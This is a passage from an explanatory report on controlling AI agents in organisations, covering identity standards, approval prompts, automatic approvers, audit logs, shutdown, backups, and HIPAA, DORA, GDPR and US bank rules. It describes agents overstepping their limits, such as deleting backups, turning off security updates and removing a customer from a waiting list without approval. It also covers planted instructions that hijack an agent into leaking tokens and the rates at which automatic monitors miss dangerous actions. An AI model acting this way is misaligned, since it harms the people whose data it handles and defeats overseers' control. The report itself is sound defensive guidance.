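The paper covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later work. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer a question. This may leave out simple search assistants, though they can disclose a salary in the same way as the bank's staff agent.

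The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles that draw on those responses. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to try.

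NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide to close the gap. It has already finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens, which it did in September (NIST, 2026). Newer NIST pages refer to "SI agents" because US federal agencies now have to write "super intelligence" instead of AI.

Engineers are also writing proposals for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI cites one, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman and colleagues, and labels it an individual draft, not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and its authors can change or abandon it. NHIMG, a site about software identities, describes a draft called AIMS that requires a system to keep track of who delegated authority to an agent, what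 the agent may do with that authority and when it ends. The token exchange in the payroll example needs the same three facts.

Companies can use existing identity standards while the new ones are still drafts. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissana (2025) recommend that agents follow strict, compatible versions of the existing standards. If a supplier claims in late 2026 to comply with "the IETF standard" for agent identity, the buyer should ask whether it means a draft. The buyer can also ask for a demonstration in which someone signs in as a marketing employee and asks the agent for the salary file.

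## Approvals, records, shutdown and recovery

An agent with a narrow access token can still make mistakes within its task. For example, a payroll agent allowed to correct March's overtime file can enter the wrong hours for everyone in it. Organisations therefore require human approval for the riskiest actions, keep records of what agents do, and prepare to shut an agent down and repair the damage.

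### Which actions go to a person

An organisation has to choose which actions need approval, because an agent that needed approval for everything would save little time. OpenAI advises requiring an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It also says a company should decide in advance what approval it requires for changing live systems and moving sensitive data.

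The approver needs to see the proposed effect, the file or system it affects, and the destination. OpenAI warns against showing only the name of a familiar service. Suppose an insurer's agent is about to email a spreadsheet. An employee asked only to approve the use of Outlook will probably agree, because the agent uses it every day. The employee can judge the request if the prompt shows that the agent will send March's claims, with 312 customers' bank details, to an address outside the company. A useful prompt shows the old and new values for an edit, and the files affected and whether anyone can recover them for a deletion.

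The harness should take these details from the action, not from the agent's explanation of it. Anthropic removes the agent's text before its automatic approver reviews an action, so that the agent can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision. An agent could mislead a human approver in the same way.

In Claude Cowork, whether a person sees a request depends on the mode the employee has chosen and on the permission set for each connector tool. Anthropic gives these combinations:

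| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Automatic mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector labels the tool destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The "Always ask" setting suits a tool that sends email, but Anthropic is still rolling it out, so some customers may not have it. The setting covers only the chosen tool, and the agent may be able to get the same information through another one. The employee's answer also replaces the automated check, so neither safeguard will stop an action the employee approves carelessly.

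If an action should never happen, blocking it is safer than asking someone to approve it. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Approval protects files only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

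Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automatic approver's refusal rate stayed the same.

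Human review added almost nothing to the automatic check in this experiment. The testers caught six commands that the automatic approver allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic approval the default. The experiment may understate how well people do in their own jobs, because the testers had no files of their own at risk and were judging commands. A claims handler may spot a wrong recipient more easily than a tester spots a dangerous line of code. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

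Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they spot danger in them, because a user may reject a plan just to get something different. The insurer could have its agent list 300 proposed corrections in one table before changing anything. An employee could then sort the table by size of correction and check the largest, which would be impossible with 300 separate prompts.

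### Where the automatic approver goes wrong

The automatic approver is a separate model that reviews an action before it runs. In the version Anthropic first described, a quick pass flags doubtful actions and a slower pass re-examines only those. The quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would have caused constant interruptions. Adding the slower pass reduced this to 0.4%, but the approver then missed 17% of real cases where Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, up from 6.6%.

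Later tests used different dangerous actions, so the rates below don't form a trend.

| Dangerous actions tested | Share the automatic approver missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the approver | 7% |

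The 17% comes from the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where an approver had wrongly allowed a dangerous action, the approver recognised the danger but mistakenly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Office requests are often just as vague, so "tidy the claims folder" could lead to the same error.

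Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically approved ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous tasks.

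In Claude Code, the automatic approver skips edits inside the project folder because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. A folder of insurance claims on a laptop often has no version control. Anthropic says automatic mode in Cowork covers connectors, plugins, browsers and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites". This doesn't make clear whether it covers ordinary edits in connected folders, so companies should plan as if nothing checks those edits.

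On this evidence, the automatic approver screens hundreds of routine commands better than a tired employee does. This doesn't mean companies should remove people from the few decisions that matter most. Anthropic says that switching to automatic approval is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. A manager who sees three clearly described payments a day may do far better than a tester who has clicked through 50 commands, though Anthropic's experiment did not test that arrangement.

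### Cowork's approval settings in November 2026

In late November 2026, Anthropic still let members of Team and Enterprise organisations use automatic approval unless an owner of the organisation's account turned it off. It was making automatic approval the starting mode for new tasks on the Team plan, while Enterprise tasks still started in manual mode, except in the Chrome side panel. Standing approval for connector tools that can write was off by default, and Cowork ignored standing approvals that members had already saved.

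Anthropic describes a requirement for approval in each task when an agent makes changes through a connector, but it also tells users that in automatic mode, a tool that needs approval can run without asking them. It is unclear whether the requirement still applies in that mode, so a person may not see every change. An organisation can check by having an agent send a harmless test email in automatic mode. If a person must approve every such message, turning automatic approval off is safer.

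Dartmouth tells its staff and students to use manual mode for sensitive work and to stop a task that starts to expand. Nobody can stop a scheduled task that runs unwatched at night, so Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive files or do things that are hard to undo.

### What a usable record contains

If an approver misses a harmful action, the organisation has to work out what the agent did. It can use an audit log, a protected record of who or what took each action, when and on whose authority. OpenAI lists the minimum information to collect, and the table applies that list to one wrong correction by the insurer's agent.

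| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the task, which agent did it, and the task itself | A claims clerk, the claims agent, task 4471 |
| The relevant instructions and policy | "Correct wrong totals", with permission to edit the March folder |
| The action and its destination | Replaced the total in claim 187, in the March folder |
| Approvals and blocks | Automatic approval, no person asked |
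| The result | Total changed from £1,240 to £12,400 |
| Links to other security records | The laptop's name and the session number |

The result of an agent's action is the most important part of a log entry for repairing mistakes. An insurer can find an altered claim from an entry that says only "file edited", but it needs the old value to correct the claim immediately. Investigators also need to know whether an action succeeded, because an agent that tried to email a file and failed has not leaked it.

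The agent must not be able to change its own log. Sending each entry to a separate system as soon as it was written would have protected the firewall logs in the Australian guidance's patching example, as long as the agent's login couldn't delete entries on that system.

A log can also contain too much. If a hospital's log stores the full text of every medical note an agent reads, the hospital has a second copy of those notes to protect. OpenAI recommends keeping enough detail to reconstruct each decision while removing or hiding sensitive content.

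### How Cowork's records improved during 2026

As of June 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's own software uses to retrieve records of how its staff use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Security programs on the laptop couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code.

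The Cloud Security Alliance pointed out that a company could not show an auditor what Claude had done on a machine. The only available record was a stream of events that Cowork can send to a company's monitoring system in a standard format called OpenTelemetry, and by default this stream left out the content of prompts. The Alliance reported a consensus against using Cowork for regulated work without additional tools.

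Anthropic then closed part of the gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a trial that let Enterprise customers retrieve each session's prompts, responses and tool activity. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates the general release to 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Sessions in the Compliance API | Security software inside the virtual machine |
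|---|---|---|
| June | No | No |
| October | Yes | No |
| Late November | Yes | In beta for local sessions on macOS and Windows |

Advice written before the end of August may therefore reject Cowork for a reason that no longer fully applies. A buyer should check the date of any security review, including a favourable one, because Anthropic changed these features several times in six months.

### What is still missing

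A transcript from the Compliance API can leave out much of what happened on the laptop. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company builds transcripts of local sessions from the requests the app sends to its servers. If an agent writes a script that renames a thousand files and prints only "done", the transcript should contain the script and the word "done", but it won't list the renamed files.

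Event streaming can fill in some of this. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream records whether a person approved each action or existing permissions allowed it. It can also record the path of each file the agent accesses, but for sessions started in the desktop app, an administrator must first enable this through a device policy. Sessions started on the web or a phone send only basic information, regardless of that policy. For shared documents, the document store's log provides a separate check.

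Some organisations have less access to records than others. The Compliance API is available on the Enterprise plan but not to public-sector organisations, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. The API also omits Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock and similar cloud services, so a bank that uses Claude Code through these services has to keep its own logs.

Anthropic normally stores transcripts of local sessions for six years, but for organisations with its HIPAA settings it stores them for at most 30 days. If a hospital with these settings discovers a leak six weeks after the session, the transcript will be gone unless the hospital has already exported it.

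A company has to turn on the Compliance API before staff start work. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that local sessions that ran while it was off can't be added to the records later. The lesson also recommends naming someone to review the records, because logging works as a control only if someone reads the logs.

Cowork stores the conversation history of local sessions on each employee's computer, and Anthropic says administrators cannot manage or delete it centrally. If an employee connects the wrong folder and Cowork summarises a disciplinary file, the company can retrieve the conversation through the Compliance API but can't use Anthropic's tools to erase it from the laptop remotely. The company can't delete the API's copy either, because the API is read-only for these sessions. That copy remains until its storage period ends.

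Transcripts can also expose secrets, because Anthropic doesn't redact passwords or personal data in them. Anyone with a key to the Compliance API can read whatever employees and agents put into the conversation.

### Why stopping an agent is only half of a shutdown

A kill switch is a means of stopping an agent and cutting it off from other systems. OpenAI treats stopping the work and revoking the agent's credentials as separate operations, because a stopped task can leave a valid token behind. Suppose a hijacked agent has a token for a company's document store:

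| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent receives a token that is valid for one hour |
| 10:05 | A planted instruction makes the agent send the token to an attacker |
| 10:12 | An employee notices and stops the task |
| 11:00 | The token expires |

The agent does nothing after 10:12, but the attacker can use the token from another computer until it expires at 11:00, unless the company has tied tokens to the software that requested them. To prevent this, the security team has to revoke the token, and the document store has to recognise the revocation. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they would accept this one even after it was revoked. In that case, the team would have to block the agent's account at the document store itself.

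Revoking credentials without stopping the agent can fail too. A script deleting files in a connected folder on a laptop doesn't need a token for the document store, so it will carry on until someone stops it.

A full shutdown therefore has several steps:

1. Stop the task, any other agents it has started and any scheduled runs.
2. Prevent the agent from getting new tokens.
3. Revoke the tokens it already has, including any it has passed to other services.
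4. Block the affected connector or outside address.
5. Try an old token and check the logs for activity after the shutdown.

A Cowork cloud session keeps running after an employee shuts the laptop, and the agent may still have access to the employee's mailbox through a connector. The employee has to stop the task itself. Scheduled cloud tasks also run while the computer is off, so someone has to pause those separately.

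The security team should be able to stop one task without stopping every agent. If 30 departments share a service account, revoking its key to stop one department's agent also interrupts the other 29, and the team may hesitate while the damage continues. With a separate credential for each task, the team can act on a suspicion, because a false alarm interrupts only one employee's work for a few minutes.

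### Stop, contain, recover and learn

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Suppose the insurer discovers that its agent has entered wrong totals in 300 claims.

The team first stops the agent and revokes its access. To contain the damage, it then makes the March folder read-only and holds any payment based on the changed totals. If other teams use the same connector or instructions, it checks their files as well. It also checks whether the agent sent any claims data outside the company, which would need a different response.

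If the insurer has already paid any of the wrong amounts or quoted them in letters, the team also has to use the log to find each affected customer, because restoring the spreadsheets won't correct the payments or the letters.

After the incident, the insurer might require approval for any correction above £1,000. It should then run the agent on copies of the same claims to confirm that the new rule stops the error. OpenAI recommends documenting in advance who responds, how they stop the agent and what has to happen before work resumes. It also recommends running drills, including an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy.

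Agents can help reconstruct what happened, but OpenAI would limit automated responses to narrow steps that people have approved beforehand. For example, a rule might automatically suspend one task after it deletes 50 files, but a person should decide whether to shut down the whole claims system.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Version history is usually the quickest way to repair a file. Many document stores keep earlier versions when someone saves a change, so an employee can restore yesterday's spreadsheet without involving the IT department. But if a store keeps only the latest 100 versions, an agent stuck in a loop could save a file 100 times and erase the last good one.

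A synchronised folder is a poor substitute for a backup because syncing copies deletions and wrong figures to other devices along with good changes. The organisation needs a separate copy that the agent's login cannot change or delete. PocketOS's hosting company kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, which an agent then deleted. An employee who puts a backup inside the folder connected to the agent makes a similar mistake.

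The backup system should use a different login, and its password should not be on any computer where an agent runs. It can also block deletion of a copy for a set number of days, even from an administrator's account. This protects the copy from an agent that finds an administrator's password.

A backup program can report success every night while missing a folder that someone moved last year. The organisation finds such faults by restoring files to a separate location, counting them, opening a sample and comparing key totals with the originals. It should also time the test, because if restoring all the files takes three days, a hospital needs a way to work without them for that long.

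### How detection and backup age determine the loss

If an organisation restores a whole folder, it loses the good work that people have done since the last clean backup. That period consists of the age of the backup when the agent made its mistake and the time it took someone to notice:

*work lost = age of the last clean backup at the time of the mistake + time to detect the mistake*

Suppose the insurer's agent overwrites the claim totals at 15:30 on a Monday, and the insurer keeps each backup for seven days. The table compares nightly backups at 02:00 with hourly backups.

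| Someone notices | Work lost with nightly backups | Work lost with hourly backups |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:30 | 14½ hours | 1½ hours |
| Thursday, 15:30 | 3 days and 13½ hours | 3 days and ½ hour |
| Wednesday of the following week | No clean backup left | No clean backup left |

Hourly backups greatly reduce the loss when someone notices an agent's error within an hour, but they make little difference when nobody notices for days. Once the backups from before the error have been deleted, every remaining backup contains it. An organisation that lets agents edit records should therefore keep some backups for months and compare important totals every day.

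A good log reduces the loss further. If it lists the 300 files that the agent changed, the insurer can restore only those and keep everything else its staff did that week. If it also contains the old totals, the insurer can re-enter them without restoring any files.

### Why restoring files does not undo a leak

An organisation can restore a deleted file if a good copy still exists. A leak creates another copy that somebody else controls, and the organisation cannot remove it by changing its own files. OpenAI warns that disclosure cannot always be undone. Even if the recipient agrees to delete the file, the organisation usually cannot confirm that no other copy exists.

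An organisation can make some leaked information useless by changing a password, which takes minutes, closing a sharing link or replacing a bank card number. But a hospital can't give a patient a new medical history, so once an agent has sent out a diagnosis, the hospital can only limit the consequences. It needs to warn the patients affected, and to identify them it needs a record of which files the agent read and where it sent them.

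## What laws, regulators and security agencies require

The law sets duties that a hospital must meet before an AI agent opens a patient's file, and it may require the hospital to notify patients if the agent sends out their diagnoses. Organisations must comply with laws such as HIPAA and can be fined for breaking them. Banks can learn from their supervisors' expectations what examiners will look at. There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, but an organisation that did so may have to explain why after a leak.

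The three main laws below, HIPAA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the GDPR, regulate access to data and systems. None of them mentions or bans AI agents, so each organisation has to work out how they apply to an agent.

### Patient records under HIPAA

The HIPAA Security Rule binds US healthcare providers, health plans and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its access standard requires them to limit access to systems that hold electronic patient data to the "persons or software programs" they have granted access rights. The wording dates from 2003 but fits an AI agent well, so a hospital has to decide what an agent may open, just as it does for a new nurse.

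Before an agent opens a patient's file, the hospital must:

- assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data
- grant access under a written policy
- give each user a unique name or number, and verify that whoever requests access is who they claim to be
- record activity in the systems that hold the data, and examine those records
- protect the data from improper changes and destruction, and keep copies it can restore
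- sign a contract with any outside company that will receive the data

HIPAA's Privacy Rule also requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit most uses of patient data to the minimum necessary. A billing agent that can open every patient's full notes would be hard to defend. The limit doesn't apply when a doctor or nurse requests data for treatment, so an agent that helps with treatment may be allowed wider access.

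The Security Rule doesn't settle whether an agent needs its own identity. The safer reading is that it does, because when an agent uses someone else's login, it's unclear who acted. The rule doesn't require a person to approve an agent's changes. Some of its measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a hospital may adopt an alternative if it documents why. The US health department proposed in January 2025 to make nearly all the measures mandatory, so a hospital should check which version applies.

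### What a provider's health-data contract covers

A company that processes patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" under HIPAA, and the two must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to follow the Security Rule, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms.

Anthropic offers such an agreement, but signing it does not cover Cowork. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* describes two separate steps:

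1. The Primary Owner of the hospital's Enterprise account enables HIPAA in the settings and accepts the agreement. The version offered there is standard, so the hospital can't negotiate it, and the hospital can't undo the step from its settings.
2. The Primary Owner applies a further HIPAA configuration to local sessions of Cowork and Claude Code. Only customers with an Anthropic account team can get this configuration, and the Primary Owner can't remove it afterwards.

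A hospital that stops after step 1 can still turn Cowork on. Staff could then use it in an account marked as HIPAA-enabled, but no agreement would cover the patient data they put into it.

After step 2, the agreement covers Cowork on an employee's computer, while cloud sessions become unavailable. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* lists what happens to each feature:

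| Feature, after the configuration | Can staff use it? | Does the agreement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Cowork session | Yes, once an owner turns Cowork on | Yes |
| Cloud Cowork session | No | Not applicable |
| Web search in Cowork | Yes, once an owner turns it on | Yes |
| Web fetch, computer use and the built-in browser | No | Not applicable |
| Connectors to document stores and mailboxes | Yes, once an owner turns each one on | No |
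| Claude in Chrome | Yes, once an owner turns it on | No |
| Local MCP servers | Yes, unless an administrator disables them | No |

The configuration closes several of the routes by which data could leave. It also means that an agent's code can run only on the hospital's own network.

Connectors are a bigger practical problem, because a hospital that keeps its records in SharePoint can't use the connector for patient data under the agreement. Staff would have to copy the records to a folder on a laptop instead, leaving the hospital with more copies to protect. Local MCP servers are easier to overlook, because an employee can set one up without involving an owner. Anthropic advises owners to tell staff to keep patient data out of available features that the agreement doesn't cover.

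Coverage is also little evidence of safety. The agreement covers the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to allow it. A hospital could therefore comply with its contract even if a coding agent deleted patient records without asking anyone. Cowork's "skip all approvals" mode is unavailable under the configuration, and its automatic mode stays off until an owner turns it on.

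### Suppliers, incidents and recovery under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It covers technology failures from any cause, so it applies whether an attacker hijacks an agent or the agent makes a mistake.

DORA requires financial companies to allow only the access to data and systems that legitimate, approved functions need. An insurer that wants an agent to check March's claims must first approve that function, then restrict the agent to the files it needs. A login that opens all claims since 2010 would be hard to justify. Financial companies must also test and approve changes to their systems before making them, and connecting an agent would normally count as such a change.

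If an outside provider runs the model, the insurer must also assess the risks before signing a contract, enter the contract in a register that supervisors can request, and remain fully responsible for complying with the law. The contract must state where the provider will process and store data, how it will protect the data, how the insurer gets the data back and what help the provider will give after an incident.

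The terms become stricter if the agent supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously harm the insurer's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The insurer then needs rights to inspect and audit the provider, and a plan for leaving it. An agent that formats slides probably doesn't support such a function, but one that decides claims probably does. DORA doesn't specify which agents count as supporting one, and an agent's role can become critical or important as staff give it more work.

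The company must notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Suppose the insurer finds at 09:00 on Monday that its agent has corrupted thousands of claims, and classifies the incident as major at 15:00. It has until 19:00 that day to send the first notice. If it sends the notice at 19:00, a fuller report is due by 19:00 on Thursday, and a final report within a month of that report. To meet these deadlines, the insurer needs activity records good enough to show quickly what the agent changed.

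DORA also requires backups and tested recovery plans. A company that restores data with its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source, a requirement that PocketOS's volume backups would not meet.

DORA does not require a person to approve each action an agent takes. An insurer could let an agent work unattended and still comply, provided the insurer has assessed and limited the risk.

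### The security duty in Article 32 of the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU, including universities and most public bodies. Article 32 requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. An organisation decides what is appropriate by weighing the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing, and how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. A provider that processes the data on the organisation's behalf has the same duty.

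Suppose a university wants an agent to sort 5,000 student applications, some of which mention disabilities. It could connect the agent to the whole admissions archive or only to this year's folder. Using only this year's folder costs almost nothing and protects every earlier applicant, so the university would struggle to defend connecting the whole archive. Using a separate computer for each application would protect students further, but Article 32 probably wouldn't require the expense.

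The article covers accidental destruction, loss and alteration of data as well as disclosure. The measures it lists for organisations to consider include regular security tests and the ability to restore data promptly. An agent that deletes the applications can cause a reportable breach even if nobody outside the university saw them. The university must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

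Article 32 also requires organisations to ensure that any "natural person" with access to personal data acts only on their instructions. An agent is not a natural person, so this rule doesn't literally cover it, but an agent that follows text planted by an outsider does what the rule is meant to prevent. The general duty to take appropriate measures covers this case, but the university has to decide for itself which measures are enough. If it gets this wrong, it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

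### How US bank supervisors treated agents in 2026

US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk does not cover AI agents. Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a quantitative model that is wrong or that staff misuse. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on this risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they planned to ask banks and others for information about such systems.

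Agents remain subject to supervision despite the exclusion. *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the vendor Roval AI, points out that the same footnote leaves banks to set controls for the tools the guidance omits through their own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), supervisors will still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

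US banks also have binding duties that predate AI agents. Under federal information-security standards, a bank must consider restricting access to customer information to authorised individuals, and adopt such controls where appropriate. It must also require its suppliers by contract to protect that information. Under a separate rule, a bank must notify its supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred.

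In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond authorised limits. By October, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they were asking what limits apply to agents, who approves agents' actions, whether a bank can trace their decisions and how it can shut them down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with what the OCC published next.

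The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including agents. It sets no new expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

The OCC's AI supervisory framework bases the strength of controls on what happens if an agent fails, not on how advanced the agent is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Examiners may also consider how sensitive the data are, how wide the agent's permissions are and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

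The OCC illustrates this with four tiers, described in Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). They range from Tier 4, the lowest risk, where a person controls the tool and no customer or financial data are exposed, to Tier 1, the highest, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. An agent that drafts replies from customers' files would therefore fall outside Tier 4 even if an employee approved every reply. The framework assigns no fixed controls to any tier.

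National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to understand what each system may do and which information it can access. It also suggests that banks check they can suspend an agent, revoke its access and reverse its actions. The article is a legal commentary on the framework, not a list of OCC requirements.

The OCC's supervisory framework for AI applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish one specific to AI and that it expects to update the framework. The FDIC has been more tentative, asking for comments on how its examiners can tell unsafe AI adoption from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as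 AI threats grow*.

### The six agencies' guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* binds nobody, but it is more specific about agents than any of the laws above. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It sorts the risks into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
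|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's |
| Design and configuration | A weak set-up leaves an opening | A support agent relies on permissions checked at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach customer accounts |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
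| Structural | A fault spreads among connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear subtasks around until the system strains, then accept each other's false results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

The categories overlap. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved both excessive privilege and unintended behaviour.

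The agencies recommend that a person approve the deletion of critical records and the sending of data out over the network. Any request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simpler automation, or dropping the task, may carry less risk.

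The guidance's two broadest demands are that organisations never grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access" and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank can meet the first demand by limiting an agent to one customer's folder, but this doesn't meet the second because the folder's contents are still sensitive.

### Whether firms can follow the guidance and still use agents on sensitive work

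Regulated firms already appear to be going beyond the limit on tasks. Reuters reports that banks are competing to adopt agents. Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look closely at agents that make payments and systems that release fraud holds. CNA reports that banks use AI in credit underwriting, but doesn't establish how much of that work agents do. These accounts indicate a trend, but its extent is unclear because none of them gives the number of agents with access to customer files.

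The US government has also given banks two different messages. Two of its security agencies signed advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. That same spring, the OCC said banks may consider using agents more for material financial decisions and stressed that this would need appropriate governance, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

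Judging a task's risk after the controls are in place would only partly reconcile the two. An agent that can read one patient's folder but cannot change anything or send anything out may well be low-risk. However, the advice also requires the task to be non-sensitive, and a diagnosis is sensitive whatever the controls. Read literally, the advice rules out most of the work that hospitals and banks would want from an agent.

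The rest of the guidance supports a looser reading. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents in stages. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, short-lived credentials for privileged actions and separate environments for high-risk agents. Much of this would be unnecessary if organisations only ever used agents for low-risk work. The guidance also calls for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself. This fits either reading, because it limits what the agent may decide, not what the organisation may later approve.

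The agencies' later statements don't make clear whether the limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks still applies. The notice from CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, repeats the warning about broad access but leaves out that limit. The notice is a short summary, so the omission may not mean that the limit has been withdrawn.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, repeated the limit on 11 August, but addressed it to individuals. It was responding to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal. The Directorate advised people to review and approve what their agents do, and advised organisations mainly on protecting their online services from other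 people's agents. It also cited the May guidance with approval, so the narrower wording is only weak evidence that it had changed its advice to organisations.

Firms that use agents for sensitive work can therefore follow the limit on access, but not the limit on tasks as written. Anthropic's customers are in a similar position. The same help article warns Cowork users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and explains how a hospital can bring patient data under its agreement with Anthropic. That agreement covers legal responsibility, so a hospital can comply with it and still face the security risk that the article warns about.

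A hospital or bank that departs from the voluntary advice should record why the task needs sensitive files, which controls limit the harm and what would make it withdraw access. It can include this in the risk assessment that HIPAA already requires, or in its records of how it assesses and manages the same kinds of risk under DORA and the GDPR. After a leak, a regulator could use the agencies' advice to help judge whether the organisation's precautions were appropriate.

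### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of file access | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, health plans and companies that handle patient data for them | Access rights for each person or program, a risk assessment, activity records and a contract with the provider | Whether an agent needs its own identity, and when a person must approve its actions |
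| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Most financial companies in the EU | Access limited to approved functions, supplier contracts, incident reports and separate systems for recovery | When an agent becomes part of a critical or important function |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law, and their processors | Security appropriate to the risk, including the risk of accidental loss | Which measures are enough for an agent |
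| US bank information-security standards | Federally supervised banks | Appropriate controls on access to customer information, and contracts with suppliers | How to apply controls written for individuals to an agent |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Nobody (not enforceable) | Nothing for agents, which it excludes | Controls for agents, which it leaves to each bank |
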